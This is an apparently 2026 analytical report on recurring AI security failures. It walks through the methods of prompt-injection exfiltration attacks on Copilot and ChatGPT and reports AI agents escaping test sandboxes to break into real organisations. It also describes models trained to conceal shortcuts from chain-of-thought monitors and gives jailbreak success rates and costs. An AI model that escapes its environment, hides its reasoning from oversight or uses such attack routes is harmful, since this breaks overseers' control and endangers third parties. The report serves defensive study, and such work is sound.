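| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot's search | A link that filled in a prompt | An image loaded through a Bing service | By June 4, 2026 |

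Rehberger's paper *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the first flaw. A malicious email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw five months after the discovery.

Six months after that fix, the security company Aim Security had a working attack that also began with an email. By then Copilot had several relevant safeguards, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but it missed them because the email read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed links from Copilot's answers but missed those written in a less common format. A list of approved sites limited where images could come from, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any other site, so the data could leave through Teams.

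An attacker who got past just the first two safeguards could still have stolen data, but only if the user clicked the link. This simpler version of EchoLeak closely resembles the flaw Microsoft fixed in 2024.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, before the attack became public on June 11, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing the less common links and embedded images from incoming emails, and reportedly an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These measures closed the route Aim Security had used, but they wouldn't affect instructions that reached Copilot in some other way.

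Reprompt used one of those other ways. Some AI assistants accept a link that opens the assistant with a question already filled in, and Copilot Personal ran such a question immediately. Anyone who could get a user to click a link could therefore give Copilot instructions. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security company Varonis, explains that Copilot's safeguard against sending out private data covered only the first web request. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by January 13, 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

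In January Varonis said that Reprompt didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June it published *SearchLeak* (2026), in which the same kind of link worked on that product's search feature. Its researchers wrote that this surprised them because they had expected the business version to have more protection. The data then left in an image request through a Microsoft service on the approved list, as in EchoLeak, but the service was part of Bing instead of Teams.

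SearchLeak therefore combined Reprompt's method of injecting a prompt with a close variant of EchoLeak's method of extracting data. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced the fix on June 4, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix and almost five months after the Reprompt fix. A thorough variant analysis of EchoLeak would have included checking the approved list for other services that fetch pages on request. Varonis now recommends that companies check their own lists for such services. A similar analysis of Reprompt would have included looking for prompt-filling links in every Copilot product.

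None of these cases is a clear regression, because nobody has reported that an original attack started working again. The fixes seem to have held against the exact attacks researchers reported, but they didn't prevent similar attacks in the same family of products.

Microsoft has fixed other Copilot flaws that outsiders can't place in this sequence. One from May 2026 has the same title as SearchLeak, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* credits a company employee with finding it. The record lists it under a broad class of input-handling mistakes but doesn't explain how the instructions got in or how the data got out, so it could be a variant of EchoLeak or unrelated.

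Another flaw, CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal. According to the United Nations University, hidden text on a web page could make Copilot save an attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, where they would influence later conversations. Varonis reported this in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on August 18, 2026. Microsoft separately credits an employee, a researcher at Varonis, and a third person with no listed employer for finding the flaw. That suggests people rediscovered it during the eight months before the fix, although Microsoft doesn't say when each of them found it.

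### Other assistants had the same ways in

Assistants from at least four companies, including Microsoft's Copilot, have had security problems with links that pre-fill a prompt. Varonis mentions earlier research on these links by Tenable in ChatGPT and by LayerX in Perplexity. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude.ai that also began with a pre-filled prompt, which contained hidden instructions. Anthropic fixed the prompt injection part of that attack.

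OpenAI's ChatGPT had a flaw similar to EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search the user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, the same month EchoLeak became public, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

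Microsoft and OpenAI had the same problem with planted text in emails, but OpenAI couldn't have solved it by copying Microsoft's restrictions on images. In EchoLeak, the data left through the user's own browser or email program, whereas in ShadowLeak it left from OpenAI's servers.

### Separate flaws with a family resemblance?

A company could reasonably reply that these are different flaws with the same name. Each product had its own code, and each company could fix its flaw on its own. The CVE Program treats flaws as separate if they can be fixed independently, so most of these would count as separate, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch separate numbers. "Prompt injection" may be as broad a label as "memory error", and two browsers don't have the same flaw just because both mishandle memory.

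The details partly support this reply. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses, two of which were familiar kinds of web bug. In one of those two, Copilot made its answer safe to display only after finishing it, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Knowing about EchoLeak wouldn't have helped anyone find that bug. The flaw in Anthropic's file tool was also an ordinary programming error, in a check on which folders the tool could open.

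But a company could have foreseen a flaw even if that flaw has its own number. A more useful test is whether knowing about an earlier flaw would have been enough to prevent a later one. It often would have been for leaks through images, because a company that had read about one such leak could have blocked images from unknown sites without seeing anyone else's code. The same is true of agents that can edit their own permissions, and of links that run a prompt without asking the user. ShadowLeak is less clear, because OpenAI could have learned from EchoLeak that emails were a risk, but not which route out for the data it needed to block.

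At the level of techniques, the same few mistakes clearly recur across companies. For example, OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub each used an approved list to restrict where an agent or its answers could send data, but the list included a site or service that an attacker could also use. In GitHub's case, the approved site was GitHub itself. Judged by exact wording, Comment and Control wouldn't count as a repeat, because Guan had to write a different text for each agent.

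### How common are these repeats?

These cases don't show how often the flaw recurs, because the researchers were looking for repeats. Guan found the pattern in Anthropic's tool and then tried it on others. Varonis took an attack that worked on one Copilot product and tried it on another. Rehberger spent a month publishing flaws that were mostly of one kind. Their reports describe successful attacks, so we don't know how many products resisted.

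Most of these repeats also aren't rediscoveries of the kind that researchers counted in Chrome and Firefox. Guan tried the same idea on three products, and this one discovery exposed a weakness that all three already had. The only well-documented rediscovery in Rehberger's series is the flaw in the ordinary code of Anthropic's file tool. A second researcher, Elad Beber, had reported it independently.

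Isbarov and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate, since they tried a fixed list of attacks on four companies' tools and found serious flaws in all four. But four companies are too few to represent the industry, and the tools all did similar work on the same platform. The Next Web mentions a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, but researchers may be less likely to publish failed attacks. To measure how often a flaw recurs, someone would have to choose the products in advance, try each newly published flaw on all of them, and report the failed attempts too.

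## Do failures in training and testing recur from one developer to the next?

Outsiders can look for jailbreaks and prompt injection flaws in finished products, but they can't inspect the systems in which a developer trains and tests its models. They usually learn about a failure there only if someone reports it. In 2026 several organisations reported two kinds of failure. Models under test reached the internet and acted against real companies, and developers accidentally let the training process penalise what a model wrote in its reasoning.

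If a lesson wasn't public when a failure was repeated, the repeat doesn't show that a developer ignored it. Most of the testing failures happened before anyone had published a warning, but the warnings about penalising a model's reasoning had been public for some time.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. They turn off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and they usually run the test on machines that should have no internet connection.

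In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Incident Report* that agents in its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

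| Organisation | When the failure happened | When it became public | Was there a public warning beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 26 to July 19 | July 16 to 21 | No |
| Anthropic | January to July 23 at the latest | July 30, with a fourth case added after August 31 | Almost certainly not |
| AISI | July 25 to 28 | August 4 | Yes, by four days |
| OpenAI | By September 20 | By November | Yes |

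It is debatable which disclosure came first. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. On July 20, OpenAI described a separate case in which a pre-release model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The choice matters little here, because AISI's tests began after all of these dates and Anthropic's earliest cases came months before them.

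Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, so it ran them for at most two days after OpenAI's statement. Its cases therefore can't show that it ignored OpenAI's experience.

AISI's tests started after the disclosure, but AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same distinction between AISI's case and Anthropic's. Willison introduced AISI's report with "It happened again", which is true of the agents' behaviour but not of the failure of isolation. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test attempts. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI could have learned from OpenAI that a model may attack real systems to pass a test, but four days is very little time to redesign a test.

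### One company's disclosure made another look

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later, and Anthropic had found three cases by the next day. However, the disclosure did not give Anthropic a fix to copy.

In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some runs with internet access. These included a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

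Nobody noticed the January case at the time. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in it, and neither had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic had noticed the case in January and published it, OpenAI would have had a warning months before its own models reached the internet. Better channels between companies wouldn't have helped with a failure no one knew about, but more thorough reviews of test records might have, as Anthropic acknowledges.

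Anthropic has since tested its models in simulations of its own cases and of incidents at other companies, including one based on parts of the Hugging Face break-in involving OpenAI. In a simulation of a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

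### Were these the same failure?

OpenAI's models got past controls meant to contain them, whereas a configuration error had left Claude's test environment connected. Either company could have fixed its problem without fixing the other's, so the two would count as separate under the CVE Program's test for software flaws. All four of Anthropic's cases arose in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. If such a supplier serves several developers, correcting its test environments could protect them all, much as a patch to shared code does.

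The models' behaviour was more alike. Both companies' models kept going when a task seemed impossible, and their attempts became more harmful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. In two of Anthropic's cases, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its practice target, and in a third it broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

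This suggests precautions any tester could take, whatever its network looks like. The tester could tell the model which systems are off limits and give it a way to abandon a task. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made those limits clear.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because Claude had apparently believed that the internet was part of the exercise. After further analysis, Anthropic later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

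A developer that relied on the July report might have checked its network settings but not its models' behaviour. Anthropic itself had seen milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models and described them in its published safety documents, but its tests before release didn't show that the problem could become this serious.

### OpenAI's fixes didn't last

The clearest repeated failures happened within OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and communicating with other agents. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after agents had disrupted an internal system. The people leading the response didn't know the significance of the earlier observations. They repaired the system and testing resumed, but by July 8 agents had regained internet access by a different method. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

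This resembles the incomplete software patches that Stone described, except that some of the missing knowledge was already inside the company.

On August 26 OpenAI said it was creating more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. Less than four weeks later, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. OpenAI had already had a warning from the July failure, but the dates alone don't establish whether the September failure had the same cause.

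### Training a model to leave things out

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. Developers read it, often with the help of another AI system, to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. But when Anthropic tried a new monitor of this kind on its July cases, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

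Training can make such checks less reliable. In reinforcement learning, or RL, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader sees the model's reasoning and deducts points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as finding the answer in a hidden file instead of solving the problem. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them.

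*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

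If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who looked only at the wording of the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty probably caused the change.

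### The warnings were already public

Before 2026, OpenAI had shown that grading a model's reasoning could teach it to hide misbehaviour, and had adopted a policy against such grading. Its chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 position paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the position paper asked developers to report when their models reason less in visible text.

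Even so, Google is at least the third developer to report the accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes Anthropic's cases and praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. But on May 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that a new automated check had found the same mistake in the training of several released models.

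| Developer | Models affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | The grader saw the reasoning, apparently because the company had not clearly decided to prevent this |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate error exposed it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes |
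| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models | The grader scored the reasoning in some training runs |
| Google | None released | A penalty for shortcuts applied to the reasoning in one small run |

Developers choose whether to disclose such accidents unless the law requires a report, so there may have been others. Google's figures also come from an existing run of unknown date, which may predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports of their accidents.

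OpenAI's case doesn't have that uncertainty. The company had demonstrated the danger itself and had a rule against the practice, so it could have learned little from a competitor's warning. It still made the mistake in models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Why knowing about the danger wasn't enough

Developers train a model on many different tasks, each of which may have its own grader. Redwood suggests that many groups at Anthropic were building these tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all, so any group could have exposed the model's reasoning to a grader by mistake. Redwood calls this speculation, but it would explain how one company made two separate technical errors. Both affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the smaller one and reported it when it released the model, but the larger one went unnoticed and later affected Mythos Preview. In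 Stone's terms, the first repair wasn't comprehensive, because the same kind of mistake remained elsewhere.

Redwood argues that a simple inspection would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one. For the smaller error, the chance is under 1%. An automated test could cover far more episodes by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

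Developers may have put off this work because the damage is hard to see. OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less informative, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Google's result was much worse, possibly because its penalty directly targeted shortcuts.

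Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be a complete fix. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalised models only for their final answers. When the penalty was for admitting to a certain kind of cheating, the models stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning too. Redwood suspects that a similar effect has made Claude's reasoning less revealing than that of OpenAI's models, and that this effect matters more than Anthropic's accidents. If so, a developer could follow the published advice exactly and still teach its model to leave things out of its reasoning.

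## Which fixes can other developers copy, and have they copied them?

Published warnings didn't stop developers from exposing a model's reasoning to its grader, because each company had to do its own work to prevent the mistake. The same is true of most safety fixes. A developer that learns how a competitor stopped an attack usually has to rebuild the fix for its own models and products, and some kinds of fix need much more rebuilding than others.

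### What can pass from one company to another

| Fix | What a second developer could receive | What it would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Training examples, and a method for making more | Train its own model on them, then attack the result |
| Safety classifier | The classifier, or the data used to train it | Adjust it to its own users and pay to run it |
| Limit on tools and data | A rule of a sentence or two | Find every place in its product where the rule applies |
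| Software patch | The corrected code | Install it, or adapt it if its own code differs |

Retraining a model makes small changes to billions of its weights, calculated from that model's own errors. In a model from another pretraining run, the weight in the same position has a different function, so the changes would be useless there. A second developer can reuse only the training examples, and even then the result may differ. Chang and colleagues gave their small models the same safety training, and the models still failed on partly different prompts.

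In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave suggested that the leading developers could share, among other things, sets of requests that models should refuse and the methods for generating them. He also discussed the risks of publishing questions that models should never answer. Such a list would tell attackers which questions experts consider most dangerous.

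A developer can also produce examples without a competitor's help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's July tests, describes using a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write harmful requests and sample answers. The team still needed outside experts to review the more technical requests.

Classifiers that read only text are easier to share, because every company's chatbot takes in and produces text. Other classifiers read a model's internal calculations to detect when it is about to give a dangerous answer. Timm and colleagues recommend these because they can be harder to get past than text filters, but every developer has to train its own version because the internal numbers mean something different in each model.

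Limits on tools and data don't depend on the model's weights. Any product can delete invisible characters before its model reads a text, whichever company trained the model. Knowing where to apply these limits is difficult, because data can leave each product by a different route, as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak showed.

Some fixes only require changing a setting. Cisco tested 15 models with attacks spread over several messages. The attacks' success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on than off. Anyone deploying that model could copy this fix immediately, though reasoning takes extra time and computing.

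A software patch is the only one of the four fixes that a second company can sometimes use unchanged. Both companies must use the same code, such as the GitHub component that several companies' coding agents used.

### Blocking a class of jailbreaks after a few examples

Much of the optimism about copying fixes comes from *Rapid Response* (2024), a study that Anthropic helped fund. Its approach is to try to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, because attackers will keep finding new ones.

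The developer starts with a few examples of a new jailbreak. A language model then writes many variations on them, a step called jailbreak proliferation in the study. Without changing the main model, the developer trains a classifier on the examples, the variations and some harmless requests, so that the classifier learns to recognise the technique and not just one prompt.

In the study's tests, this made jailbreaks succeed substantially less often, whether or not they resembled the examples. The classifier's refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The variations were important for recognising new jailbreaks from a few examples.

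This makes a short list of jailbreaks valuable to a competitor. Birch could take a few examples from Alder, generate its own variations and train its own classifier without learning anything about Alder's model. Birch would also avoid the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, whose safeguard blocked known prompts but often missed reworded ones.

The method works only after the developer notices the jailbreak, and an attacker who uses one quietly provides no examples. *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection among the problems that need more research.

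Later work suggests that quick updates are practical. Piet and colleagues kept their classifier accurate by retraining it every week, and Anthropic took 18 days to block the technique that Amazon had reported in Fable 5.

Anthropic already had much of the necessary system by then. According to Timm and colleagues, the company published a method called Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 and deployed it with Claude Opus 4 that May. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden content. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of safeguards in July 2025. The releases were so close together that the companies probably worked in parallel, and nothing in either release shows that one company copied the other.

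### What copying costs

A classifier requires extra computation because a second AI system has to read the requests, the answers or both. Classifiers that use the model's internal calculations need less, since the model has already done most of the calculations. But Gleave warned in the Cognitive Revolution interview that several monitors relying on the same calculations may fail together. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks.

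Users may also have to wait, because a product has to finish checking an answer before displaying it. In SearchLeak, Copilot did this check too late. Gleave estimates that developers need about a year of repeated testing and improvement to get safeguards ready for a product.

The drawback that customers notice most is the refusal of harmless requests, and how often this happens depends on who the customers are. Suppose Alder's classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of general questions and 2% of programming requests. Alder receives 10 million harmless requests a day, of which 5% concern programming, so it wrongly blocks 19,500. Birch receives the same number, but 80% concern programming. If Birch copies the classifier unchanged, it will wrongly block 162,000 requests a day, more than eight times as many.

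Gleave ran into a mild case of this when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated the question as a biology request and passed it to a less capable Opus model. He thinks developers can accept such wide safety margins in biology but not in cybersecurity, where malicious code can closely resemble ordinary code and coding customers bring in much of the revenue.

A test that rewards only refusals doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything wouldn't come first.

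### FAR.AI's test of four companies' models

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard shows how differently companies can fare against the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. They usually adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely.

A program randomly combined the techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. All the attacks were set in advance, so none could adapt to a model's answers.

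The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Half asked for specialised technical information without stating a purpose, and the other half were openly harmful. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one field.

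| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

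The expert hadn't tailored those attacks to any model, but 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% were for Gemini. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all the attacks.

The high counts are more likely to be underestimates than overestimates. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it was usable, addressed the request and contained enough of the dangerous details on a list prepared for that request. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the automatic scoring wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

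### What the dollar figure measures

The $58 for Grok is the cost of FAR.AI's random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search must therefore have cost about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These figures exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they apply only to an attacker who already has it.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first success:

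cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

In this calculation, the attacker tests each attack on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about 100. Timm and colleagues also adjusted for near-identical jailbreaks, because an attacker is less likely to find any of ten versions of one idea than any of ten separate ideas.

The estimated price of breaking a model depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cybersecurity on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24. Its estimate for a first success is $206, which rises to $954 if the attacker skips the quick test and checks every attack thoroughly. The same two first-success estimates for Gemini are $581 and about $6,200. Grok was the cheapest to break under every method, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

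The $14,000 figure is instead a minimum cost, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT. If three in every 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. Finding none in a sample that size therefore suggests they are rarer, and FAR.AI calculated the minimum cost from an upper limit of this kind on how common they are. The figure is the same for both models in all five fields, so it can't show which is better protected.

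It also applies only to this kind of search. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch. Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's current safeguards.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a standard that covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak built from the listed techniques can reliably get usable help from it.

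The standard lets developers choose their own defences, but Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal calculations, separately filtering its inputs and outputs, and training it to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also recommend combining attack techniques in tests, because a model that resists each one alone may fail when an attacker uses several together.

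A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which may be the most effective kind against well-protected models. The leaderboard excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them.

A shared test still meets a need. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them between models. However, FAR.AI chose the techniques, wrote the standard and ran the test, and another group might reasonably have set a different standard.

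### Does the gap show a failure to copy?

FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found already has a defence in some other company's product. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks, so existing systems can block them. But FAR.AI tested each system as a whole and didn't establish which part stopped which attack, so Google and SpaceXAI would still have to work out what to copy.

Different policies explain very little of the gap, since the four companies evidently agree that their models should refuse all 360 requests. Timm and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave a harmful answer to one request at least once, and Grok did so for 15 requests. When asked whether the requests were harmful, the models answered yes or blocked the question in every case but one, which involved Grok.

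Policies may differ more on borderline requests, which FAR.AI tried to exclude. Anthropic has published a list of which cybersecurity harms Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. Another company could reasonably choose a different list.

Lack of technical ability isn't a good explanation either, because Gemini and Grok were much better protected in biology than in other fields. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but it found universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok in every other field. The next table shows how often each company's system blocked a request before the model began to answer when FAR.AI used no jailbreak, averaged over the two types of request.

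| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI already had systems that blocked most biology requests but no cybersecurity requests. Both companies could have started by extending their own defences to cybersecurity instead of copying a competitor's.

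Early blocking is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemistry requests early and still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry, so its other safeguards must have worked. Grok failed even though it blocked more than a third of the chemistry requests.

The companies' priorities explain the evidence better. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave said all the companies had started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. SpaceXAI's progress follows this pattern. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

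Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as a top priority while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap".

The slower companies have a partial excuse, because some fields are harder to protect than others. International treaties publicly list chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, and much of it also has legitimate industrial uses. FAR.AI's reviewers disagreed more in chemistry and explosives than in the other fields about whether requests were clearly harmful. A strict chemistry classifier may therefore block more legitimate questions. The excuse is weaker for cybersecurity, because Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools and accepted the drawbacks of stronger safeguards.

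Anthropic published its classifier method about 17 months before FAR.AI's tests. If safeguards take a year to develop, the other companies had enough time to copy it. The tests show that Google and SpaceXAI hadn't reached the same level of protection, but not why, because there is no public record of whether they tried to copy the method. Given the evidence on biology, the most likely reason is that they chose to prioritize other work.

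An attack that works on two companies' models is even weaker evidence of a failure to copy. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the security company Mindgard found that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images also worked on Grok. SpaceXAI could have copied OpenAI's fix only if OpenAI already had one that worked.

### Fixes for models that anyone can download

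DeepSeek is a clearer example of a company leaving a known problem unfixed. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. DeepSeek could have found this weakness without a competitor's help by trying the published prompt on its new model.

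DeepSeek can put a classifier on its own service, but people can also download the model and run it without one. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without classifiers for this reason. Developers of these models can copy fewer of Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences, and have to rely on what the model itself has learned. That isn't much protection so far. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

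Gleave is more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of pretraining text so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Another developer could copy the method, but only for a new pretraining run, and Gleave thinks companies are reluctant to change the most expensive stage of training. FAR.AI can repeat the training of a small NVIDIA model for about $100,000 and a larger one for around $2 million, so researchers could test such filters without a leading developer's budget.

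### The companies' responses and newer models

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, responded that people shouldn't treat FAR.AI's results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

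Shah's objection has some merit because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this but cite research in which jailbroken versions of recent models kept their abilities. They also doubt that differences in accuracy could explain such a large gap between the companies.

All four companies have released newer models since July, and other groups have tested some of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% and 2.9%.

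Google still trails OpenAI on this measure, but we can't tell from these figures whether the gap has narrowed since July, because Gray Swan averages over many attempts, whereas FAR.AI looked for single attacks that work on most requests. A model could have a low average and still be vulnerable to one very reliable jailbreak. Unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's test, Gemini 4 Neon did no better in biology than in chemistry, but the different methods could also explain this.

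Grok's ranking depends even more on the test. F5, which sells security products, places Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards after Grok 4.5, or F5's attacks may miss the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

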